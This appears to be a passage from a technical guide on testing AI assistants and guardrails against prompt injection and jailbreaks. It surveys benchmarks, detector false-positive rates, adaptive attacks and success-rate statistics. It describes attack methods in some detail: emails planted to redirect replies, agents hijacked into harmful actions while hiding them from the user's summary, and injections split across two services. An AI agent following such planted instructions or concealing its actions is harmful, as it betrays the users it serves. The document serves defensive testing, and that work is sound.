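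CAISI now has a private test, HijackEval, in which an agent works with invented emails, calendars and documents. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used it on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. For each model, CAISI picked the strongest of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading US models. The best open-weight models seem to have improved since then, although these two come from different developers.

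CAISI also used software that repeatedly generates new attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. This test covered only one attacker task and one attack route, so it provides limited evidence. The closed models also had their developers' safeguards switched on, while the open-weight models ran without extra protection, as they would on a company's own servers. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between products, but it doesn't show which model is more resistant without those safeguards.

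### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. In one, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary for the user.

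Competitors hijacked every model at least once. The success rate per attempt ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes continued at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. The competitors had advantages that real attackers usually lack, since they could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the agent had only one turn to respond, so the competition didn't test attacks that build up over a long conversation.

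CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A company with a limited budget could therefore collect attacks that have worked on more resistant models and try those first. It will need to renew the collection. Gray Swan, which runs the competition, had held it several more times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

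### AgentRedBench and vague requests

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, June 2026) describes a test that is closer to the company assistant. Its 215 scenarios use simulated versions of 24 workplace services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Google Drive. A language model writes a new attack for each run and can revise it after a failure, up to five attempts in all. Another instance of the same model judges the result. Attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of eight models, and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash.

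These figures are higher than the competition's, but the two measure different things. The competition counted single attempts, whereas AgentRedBench counts a scenario as a success if any of five attempts worked, even partly. Dingeto and Leeney also started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly succeeded. For this reason, they call their rates upper bounds and put more trust in the ranking of the models. Haiku's place in that ranking is doubtful, since they chose the scenarios for its failures, but this doesn't affect Sonnet's lead over the OpenAI and Google models. Both researchers work for the company StackOne and use the benchmark to promote a guardrail they built, so an independent run would be useful.

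In a smaller experiment on 96 scenarios, one attack succeeded 55% of the time. Repeating it up to three times raised the rate to 69%, and rewriting it after each failure raised it to 77%. With so few scenarios, the difference between repeating and rewriting could be chance. A further 50 scenarios used two services, with the planted text in one and the harmful action in the other, and the attacks succeeded against Haiku in 34 of them. A tester who checked each of the assistant's connections separately would miss such attacks.

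AgentRedBench's attacks mostly avoid obvious commands and exploit gaps in what the user asked for. Suppose an employee tells the assistant to reply to anything urgent. A planted email can include a reply address, and the assistant may use it because the employee never said where replies should go. Attacks that required the assistant to exceed an explicit limit, such as an instruction to change only one field of a record, succeeded at most 2% of the time against any model.

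*AutoDojo* found a similar pattern in AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its attacks against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% of the time when the user specified everything. There were few cases, but the pattern held reasonably well in the other settings.

A test made up of precise requests will therefore make an assistant look safer than it is, because employees don't write that way and a company can't expect them to start. The company can instead change the application so that a reply always goes to the sender of the original message, as Dingeto and Leeney recommend, rather than to an address the model chooses. A tester can then check the change without the model by sending the email tool a reply with a different address and seeing whether the tool rejects it.

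## Testing the guardrails

A rule that allows replies only to the original sender works the same way every time, so a tester can check it quickly. Many guardrails are less exact. A prompt injection filter has to estimate whether text is an attack, so it will miss some attacks and flag some harmless text, and a useful test measures both errors.

### Where guardrails sit and how they fail

In the company assistant, the errors of each kind of guardrail might look like this:

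| Guardrail | What it checks | Missed attack | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Questions, and sometimes documents | A supplier's planted text reaches the model | An employee can't ask about a suspicious email |
| Output filter | The model's answer | A colleague's salary appears on the screen | The assistant withholds the HR department's phone number |
| Check on actions | Requests to use a tool | An invoice goes to a stranger | A legitimate email doesn't go out |

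A guardrail can use a pattern list, a small classifier, a general language model or a probe, which is a classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects.

Simple rules can miss attacks and flag harmless prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors that included a set of hand-written patterns. These patterns caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test, but flagged 23% of a separate set of harmless prompts about security and similar subjects.

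### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

- Detection rate = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks
- False positive rate = harmless texts flagged ÷ all harmless texts

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. A detector that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a public detector that came close to this, catching 99.8% of attacks but also flagging 82.4% of harmless texts. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

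Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* shows how much the second number can matter. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared three cloud platforms in early 2025. It set every filter to its strictest level and sent each platform 123 known jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts. The input filters blocked:

| Platform | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
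|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platforms 2 and 3 did about equally well on jailbreaks, with a difference of only two prompts. But Platform 3 blocked 131 harmless prompts, while Platform 2 blocked six. Mathematics questions made up 95 of the 131, so a company whose users rarely ask them might see fewer false alarms.

Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. It didn't name the platforms, so a buyer can't use the results to choose one, and the platforms have had well over a year to change. Platform 3 may simply have had a stricter top setting, so a fairer comparison would adjust the thresholds until each platform had the same false positive rate.

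To set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, a tester scores a sample of harmless text and picks the value that only 1% of the sample exceeds. The sample has to resemble what real users send. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate using 200 prompts from a curated collection. At those thresholds, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which of four older open-weight models it was used with.

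When the researchers reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, false positives returned to about 5%, but detection fell. On Llama 2, the same detector's average detection rate across 12 kinds of jailbreak went from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% rate had depended on a threshold that would have blocked about a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

Developers often publish a detector's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Tehabsim and colleagues found one kind of jailbreak on which a detector had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of attacks at the chosen threshold. Most of those attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but not higher than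 the top few per cent of them, where the threshold has to be.

A small change in the threshold can also have a large effect. On Llama 2, detection of the same kind of jailbreak rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the detectors with the best overall ranking were not always the best at low false positive rates. A buyer should ask for the detection rate at a false positive rate the company could accept.

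### How many alarms are real

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks. Suppose an application receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

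Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are real. Checking them all at two minutes each would take a person about 365 hours. If the application automatically blocked every flagged request, it would reject nearly 10,000 legitimate ones.

If the filter also caught the remaining 50 attacks, still only about 9% of alarms would be real. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 49%. Once a filter catches most attacks, the company may therefore gain more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few attacks.

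The same filter would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. With 1,000 of each, it would raise 950 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. Many papers report an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. This filter's F1 would be 0.97 on the balanced test set and 0.16 in the application.

*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of another detector, limits false positives to 1% across all its test data. According to the paper, users report alert fatigue and start ignoring or bypassing the detector above roughly this rate. The right limit for a company also depends on its traffic and what happens after an alarm.

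False alarms add up faster in agents, because a filter may check every tool output during a task. If errors are independent, a filter with a 1% false positive rate has about an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a task with 20 outputs. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) found that ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on the AgentDojo benchmark, enough to interrupt 69.1% of the tasks.

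### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Researchers often combine several public collections of attacks and harmless prompts, train a detector on most of the examples, and test it on the rest. The test examples are new to the detector, but they come from the same collections as the training examples. If one collection contains only attacks and another only business emails, the detector can score well by learning to tell which collection an example came from.

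Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, used 18 collections of texts to check whether probes rely on recognizing which collection a text came from. In the usual test, a probe on the model Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole collection at a time, it fell to 0.912. Across the four models in the main comparison, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A separate classifier identified a text's collection 96.6% of the time, which suggests the shortcut would be easy to learn.

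The results also varied between models. For one held-out set of attacks on agents, the probe on Llama caught 98.9%, while one on a small Qwen model missed them all. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

In 2025, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* recommended a detector called PIGuard for indirect prompt injection, reporting that it caught 96% of the email attacks and 94% of the table attacks in the BIPIA benchmark. Liu later found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the BIPIA attacks that were not in that data, but only 2.1% of the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

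PIGuard had evidently learned to find attacks in text that looks like BIPIA's. At its default threshold, it also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, including a message that said only that a password had been updated. A Horizon-Labs detector trained on the kind of text agents read did much better, catching 82.2% of AgentDojo attacks and all the attacks in a second agent test, again at a 1% false positive rate. But it caught only 37.7% of attacks on BIPIA, so it isn't the best choice for every kind of text either.

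Changes in subject matter can also cause errors that a single average would hide. Shire and Kim tested detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming text. One detector, based on the small language model DistilBERT, caught at least 99% of attacks in the first three subjects but only 43.5% in programming text. It also flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal examples, although that share varied widely between training runs.

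Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data but flagged about 31% of harmless prompts from public collections on subjects such as security and system prompts. This was a stress test, so the rate in normal use should be lower, though a security team that asks the assistant about phishing all day might see a similar rate. Even with adjusted thresholds, none of the three detectors they trained could keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of these prompts. Training on more hard but harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written themselves, but left many on those from public sources.

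*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tests how well detectors work when the form of the attack changes. Biswas set the thresholds of three detectors to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary direct prompts, then left them unchanged. The detectors missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks, but between 69% and 97% of instructions that were hidden in documents and changed how the assistant would answer. One detector, ProtectAI v2, also flagged about 40% of harmless documents at the same threshold.

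Biswas emphasises that the detectors scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. This is partly because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, and an attack was missed only if it scored below the threshold. But the larger of Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 detectors gave all the hidden instructions, including those it caught, an average score of about 0.003. A company that sends only inputs with middling scores to a human reviewer would therefore miss most of these attacks. By contrast, Shire and Kim's best detector wrongly gave nearly a third of the harmless security prompts a score of 0.9 or more in one run.

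A company can avoid some of these surprises by building a test set from its own application. Liu first ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, without a language model or any planted attacks, and recorded the outputs as harmless. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that changed as an attack. For the company assistant, testers could collect retrieved passages and tool outputs from a few hundred ordinary questions, then plant attack text in the test copy and ask the same questions again.

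Detectors with few false alarms on one of Liu's agent benchmarks usually had few on the other, but their rankings by detection rate did not carry over reliably. False alarm rates on ordinary emails and web pages also did not predict those on tool outputs well. It is therefore worth measuring false alarms on the application's own data before spending time on attacks.

### Using a language model as the detector

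A general language model may understand an unfamiliar document better than a small classifier, but how well it detects attacks depends on the model and what it is asked. Fomin gave the same model different instructions, and it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, with false positive rates between 1.4% and 18.9%. The instructions that led it to catch the most injections also led it to flag 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection. Liu used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which caught fewer attacks on agents than the best specialised detectors.

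*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested detectors on legal contracts and found that more capable models did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had fewer false positives than the best specialised detectors and caught four times as many of the attacks they were meant to find. The researchers then had Haiku read every document and pass anything suspicious to Opus. This caught 90% of attacks with no false positives, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for every document.

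A language model used to detect attacks can itself be attacked, because the text it reads may contain instructions addressed to it. Biswas found that such instructions increased the share of attacks that one model missed from 71% to 81%. Testers should attack the detector as well as the assistant it protects.

### Static and adaptive testing

A static test set is a fixed list of known attacks that testers run unchanged against every system. It costs little to run, is repeatable, and helps testers compare versions. Any attack that works gives them a useful result straight away. If every attack fails, the guardrail may still be vulnerable to other attacks, because its developers may have trained it on the same list or on very similar attacks.

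In adaptive testing, testers learn how the guardrail works, watch what it blocks, and adjust their attacks before trying again. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it takes more skill and time, and different teams may get different results.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of them. Under adaptive testing, it was above 90% for most of the 12.

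Four of the 12 defences were detectors of the kind a company might put in front of an assistant. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, but in each one, at least one participant in a human competition succeeded.

These tests assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on the detectors could see each detector's score. Real attackers often lack these advantages, and the researchers didn't try to measure how expensive an attack would be. Newer models may also resist more of the attacks that get past a filter, as the low success rate in *AutoDojo*'s tests on DeepSeek-v4-Pro suggests. The results show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a defence will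 hold, but they don't mean that nine in ten attacks on any guarded product will work.

Liu, Fomin, Tehabsim, and Shire and Kim measured detection rates against static attacks, so an attacker who adapted to those detectors would probably evade them more often. The false positive rates they measured don't have this problem, because harmless users aren't trying to beat the filter.

Testers should record what they knew about the guardrail and whether they could see its scores, because an attack that needs such access to succeed is less worrying. Nasr and colleagues still recommend giving human testers details of every defence, because the system's security shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it is defended.

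### Guardrails as one layer

Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. A guardrail can be worth having even if an expert can beat it, provided the company has other protections and doesn't treat the guardrail as a guarantee.

If an input filter stops 80% of a fixed list of attacks, the model resists 80% of those that get through, and the two fail independently, only 4% of the attacks succeed. In a similar test, Biswas sent attacks to two small open-weight models without any other protection. About two in five worked, and the attacks that detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught. Biswas sees this as a weakness, since the detectors didn't pick out the dangerous attacks. The two larger detectors still caught 32% to 47% of the attacks that worked on the unprotected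 models.

This calculation doesn't hold against an adaptive attacker, who looks for attacks that beat both layers. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem. Combining layers that fail for different reasons makes more sense. Rewording a document may get it past a filter and get the model to follow its instructions, but it won't change whether the email tool accepts an outside address.

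Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of filters used as a layer of defence. They are trained to recognise harmful content described in a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The first tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), outside testers in a bug-bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws, looked for one jailbreak that would work on ten forbidden questions. They knew how the system was built. A language model used a marking scheme to judge how much harmful detail they had extracted.

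That prototype prioritized resistance to attack and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate too high for a commercial product. Anthropic then tested an improved version with automated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and the increase in refusals on live traffic was too small to be statistically significant.

The next version checked each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. In human testing this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, according to Anthropic, but required 50% more computing. Anthropic reduced the extra computing by using two stages. A classifier that needs little computing checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. More false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead to a second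 check instead of a refusal.

The first stage of the final system is a probe. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to a summary by United Nations University, and only those go to the more compute-intensive classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system refuses 0.05% of live traffic and uses one-fortieth of the computing of the single-stage version. At that rate, it would refuse 500 of every million requests, compared with 440,000 for the first prototype. Some of those 500 refusals are presumably correct, so the false positive rate should be slightly lower than 0.05%.

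Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking versions of the newer system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that no attack on the final design got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This result does not rule out attacks that got equally detailed answers to some of the questions, and an attacker may want only one answer.

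Anthropic ran or organised these tests itself. The UK's AI Security Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude, although some jailbreaks took its experts hours to find rather than minutes. These results suggest that well-funded filters can make an attack much harder but not impossible.

The company behind the assistant can't expect the same results from an ordinary injection filter. Few employees ask about nerve agents, so a filter for that subject can be strict without bothering many people. But instructions in documents are much more common, and a harmless procedure for filing expenses can look a lot like instructions planted by an attacker. A company that rents a closed model also can't install its own probe, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

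One layer can also make it hard to tell how well another works. When Unit 42 turned off the input filters and sent the same 123 jailbreaks, the three platforms' output filters blocked two, one and none. The counts were low partly because the model refused many of the requests, which left nothing harmful to block. To test an output filter, testers should give it harmful answers directly, such as an invented salary, and see whether it stops them. They should then test all the layers together, because an attack matters most if it gets through the whole system.

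### Testing the wiring

Even an accurate filter can't block text that never passes through it. In the company assistant, the input guardrail checks the employee's question before the retriever finds any documents, so it would miss an injection in the supplier's PDF. Testers can check for this gap by setting the filter to block a harmless marker phrase and planting that phrase in a document. If the phrase reaches the model, the filter is in the wrong place or needs to run again after retrieval.

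Long documents need a separate test. Many of the detectors that Liu tested process at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, at a time. The application has to split longer text into pieces and check each one, or the filter will process only the beginning. Testers can put the marker phrase at the start, middle and end of a document to confirm that the filter checks all of it.

Some requests may reach the model without passing through the guardrail. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), notes from a podcast for software testers, describes applications that send model traffic through a gateway, a separate service that applies the safety checks. A background task may still be able to call the model directly. For example, the company assistant might have a nightly job that summarises new documents and was written before anyone installed the gateway. Testers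 should list every account that can call the model and try a direct call from each. The model's interface should reject every call except those from the gateway's account.

According to the notes, a text filter may not check tool actions. Testers should trigger a forbidden tool request and confirm that the guardrail blocks it before the tool runs. An alert that arrives after an email has been sent is useful for an investigation, but it doesn't prevent the harm.

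A text detector may be a poor fit for this job even if the application sends it every tool request. Fomin points out that Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, another detector from Meta, cannot take in descriptions of the tools an agent can use. Mozilla.ai had two adaptable judging models decide whether each of 13,054 function calls (structured requests to use a tool) was relevant and complete. According to *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, neither scored above an F1 of 0.5, and one model often gave different answers for the same call when run repeatedly.

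Those calls contained mistakes rather than attacks, and the judging models weren't made for the task, so newer ones may do better. An ordinary permission check is still safer for rules the company can state exactly, such as who may receive salary files. A judging model can handle questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an email fits the employee's request.

Testers also need to find out what happens when the guardrail stops responding. The application can "fail open" and continue without the check, or "fail closed" and stop. AI in Testing Daily recommends making the safety service time out or return an error during a conversation. The application should stop safely, record the failure and send no unchecked answer. If the application fails closed, a broken filter can take the assistant offline, so the company may want a backup filter, or a reduced mode in which the assistant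 can answer simple questions but can't use tools.

Output filters act after the model has started writing, so if the application displays each word as it arrives, the employee may read half a salary table before the filter blocks it. Testers should check what appeared on the screen as well as the final message. They should also block an answer in the middle of a longer task and check that the application recovers without freezing or repeating an action it has already taken.

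The names of settings can be misleading too. According to Unit 42, "low" commonly means the strictest filtering on cloud platforms, because it refers to how much risk the customer will tolerate. Someone who chose "high" to get the most protection would get the least. Running a few known test prompts would reveal the mistake.

Before letting a filter block anything, the company can run it in a log-only mode, which records what it would have blocked. AI in Testing Daily suggests trying harmless conversations, borderline questions and risky prompts that are several sentences long, and reviewing flags on questions separately from flags on answers. The two checks may need different thresholds. A pilot with real employees would also supply realistic harmless text, which Tehabsim and colleagues found important for setting thresholds. The logs may contain salaries and other private data, so they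 need their own access controls.

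## Running the tests and measuring the results

Whether the target is a model, an application or a guardrail, somebody has to send the attacks, decide which ones worked and turn the outcomes into numbers. Results vary from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat attacks many times and automate most of the work. Their tools offer different attacks but share a loop:

1. Choose a test case, which combines a goal, such as getting the company assistant to reveal a salary, with an attack meant to achieve it. The attack may come from a fixed list, from software that rewords known attacks, or from a language model that writes new ones.
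2. Send it to the target, which may be the bare model or the whole application.
3. Judge the response. The judge can be a text search, a check on what the application did, a language model or a person.
4. Log everything and go on to the next case.

In adaptive testing, the judge's verdict also goes back to whatever wrote the attack, which revises it and tries again.

A useful log contains the exact text sent, the full response, any tool requests, the verdict, the model version and the settings, especially temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Testers can use this log to apply a better judge to old responses or calculate a different kind of rate, when they might otherwise have to rerun the tests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ran their own experiments because the logged data from earlier work was not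 enough for their analysis.

The log should also include the date of each test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now regularly runs a set of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Between 6 October and 5 November, most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to about 57%. A company that rents a model may therefore have outdated results even if it has changed nothing itself.

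### Four widely used tools

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 tools using the makers' own documentation. It hasn't tested them against each other, so it can help a buyer work out what each tool is for but not which finds the most. Four of the free, open-source ones had these latest releases on 9 November 2026:

| Tool | Maker | Main use | Latest release |
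|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks | 0.17.1, 16 October |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Scripting attacks, including ones that take several turns | 1.1.0, 4 September |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Testing an application's quality and security as developers change it | 0.125.1, 25 October |
| Inspect | UK's AI Security Institute | Evaluating models and agents generally | 0.3.288, 7 November |

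Garak is the tool closest to a conventional vulnerability scanner. The tester points it at a model, picks the probes to run and reads the results. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents it as a way for a team with an open-weight chatbot to run its first scan on hardware it already owns.

PyRIT is a Python framework that security teams use to write their own attack programs. It takes more skill to use than a scanner but suits attacks in which each step depends on the target's last answer. Promptfoo can run automatically each time developers submit new code, so a careless change to the system prompt shows up before release. Inspect is a general framework for evaluations, including security tests.

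Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, which is relevant to a company using it to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's, although anyone can read the code. The free edition allows up to 10,000 probes a month. A test with 200 goals and 50 attempts at each would use the whole allowance.

Agent Security Index suggests checking, among other things, whether a tool can attack the real application, send indirect prompt injections and hold a multi-turn conversation. The tools also need protection. Tencent's A.I.G, another open-source tool, has a web platform without a login, and its developers warn users not to expose it to the public.

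### What people add

In their review, Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red teaming as slow, expensive, sometimes inconsistent and hard to scale. An automated program can repeat thousands of attempts after every change to the assistant. Programs that write new test cases can also go beyond fixed lists. The review cites ASTRAL, an automated test generator that exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than static test suites did.

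People can notice an odd answer and pursue it, and they may know about harms that nobody put on the list, such as those specific to a language. According to Srivastava and colleagues, JailBench, a set of tests designed for Chinese, uncovered weaknesses that English-centred tests had missed. Siva Kumar's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026) describes how Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance brings in universities, researchers and regional experts.

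Public competitions attract many more people than a company could hire, and they supply attacks for automated tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 competition challenges, and the company reports 8.5 million red-teaming conversations in all. It keeps its test items private so that developers don't end up training on them.

Some evidence suggests that human testers and automated searches find different things. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's automated search. On GPT-6 Astra, the automated search found new jailbreaks, while four private firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Neither case is a fair comparison, because the human testers and the programs had different access and definitions of success.

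In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people did better than the automated attacks. This doesn't show that a typical human tester does better than the software, because many people tried each scenario and only one had to succeed. A company would do best to have people look for new attacks and then automate the ones that work.

Finding a serious leak once is enough to show that it exists, but testers need to measure rates to learn how often it happens or whether one system is safer than another.

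### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge decides were met, given a stated number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite the name, it is usually not the share of attacks that work. But usage varies, and Srivastava and colleagues define it as the share of all probes that produce a jailbroken response.

The two definitions can give very different answers. Suppose testers choose ten goals for the company assistant and make 20 attempts at each, and ten of the 200 attempts succeed:

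| Where the successes fall | Share of attempts | Share of goals met at least once |
|---|---|---|
| All on one goal | 5% | 10% |
| One on each goal | 5% | 100% |

In the first case, the company has one weak spot to deal with. In the second, an attacker who keeps trying can get anything on the list.

The success rate also depends on whether the attacker can switch methods. If one jailbreak works on four of the ten goals and another works on a different four, the best single jailbreak has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can use either has a rate of 80%. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers have used "Top-1" for both calculations, so readers have to check how each paper calculated its figure. Attacks may also score better on the goals testers used to develop them than on new ones.

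The goals need checking too. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, for which probes unrelated to banking could give a misleading rate. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. Several, such as a request to explain how adult websites charge subscribers, don't break any reasonable reading of a developer's policy. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly not break it in two, and that the other seven were borderline.

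Chu and colleagues reported success rates of 31% to 52% on these prompts with no jailbreak at all. Some of those successes were probably models answering reasonable questions. For the same reason, it is risky to conclude that a model is weaker on one subject than another, because the prompts on the first may be easier to get answered.

### How repeated attempts change the rate

If an attack on a goal succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

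1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Even a small p can lead to near-certain success:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

If an attack achieves its goal in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries it ten times will most likely see no successes, but an attacker who tries it 392 times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98).

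The formula applies to an attacker who repeatedly sends the same prompt to a model that samples each answer independently. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better, while one will do worse if the company blocks their account after 20 suspicious messages. The number of attempts in a test should therefore be based on the threat model.

Putting an average success rate into the formula for repeated attempts is also a mistake without knowing how the rate varies between goals. Suppose 20% of single attempts succeed against each of two systems. In the first, the attacker always achieves a fifth of the goals and never achieves the rest, so the rate stays at 20% however many attempts are made. In the second, every attempt at any goal has a 20% chance of success, so after 49 attempts at each goal the attacker will have achieved practically all of them.

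Chouldechova and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, at different temperatures. The average success rate on a single attempt stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But raising the temperature gave more prompts a small chance of success instead of almost none, so a larger share of prompts succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

Single-attempt figures for newer models are hard to interpret because they don't show how much the success rate rises with repeated attempts. Gray Swan reports that one attempt on its chemical-weapons test has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts are independent, Astra's rate after 50 attempts could be anything from 1.4%, if attacks always succeed on a few goals and never on the rest, to about 51%, if all goals are equally hard. Testers can narrow this range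 by reporting results for each goal or rates for several numbers of attempts.

Testers can report the estimated cost of an attack instead of a rate, as FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* does. A cost is easier to compare with what the attacker would gain, but the estimate still depends on which attacks the testers thought of.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose every attack fails. The true success rate may still be above zero, because an attack with probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, testers can set this equal to 0.05:

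(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of n attack attempts succeeds, testers can rule out a true success rate above about 3/n at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, n attempts with no successes would happen less than 5% of the time. The 3/n approximation works when the rate is small.

| Attempts without a success | Rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above about 26% |
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 1,000 | Above about 0.3% |
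| 10,000 | Above about 0.03% |

The approximation is a little high for very small tests, where it would give 30% for ten attempts.

After 1,000 attempts with no successes, the true success rate could still be just under 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out rarer failures takes much larger tests. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, models broke into real systems in about one run in 23,500, and it would take roughly 70,000 runs without a break-in to rule out a rate that low.

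The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent samples of the attacks the company cares about. If testers send 30 prompts ten times each, they have 300 attempts but only 30 different prompts. Even if none of those prompts could ever work, the testers could conclude only that no more than about 10% of similar prompts would.

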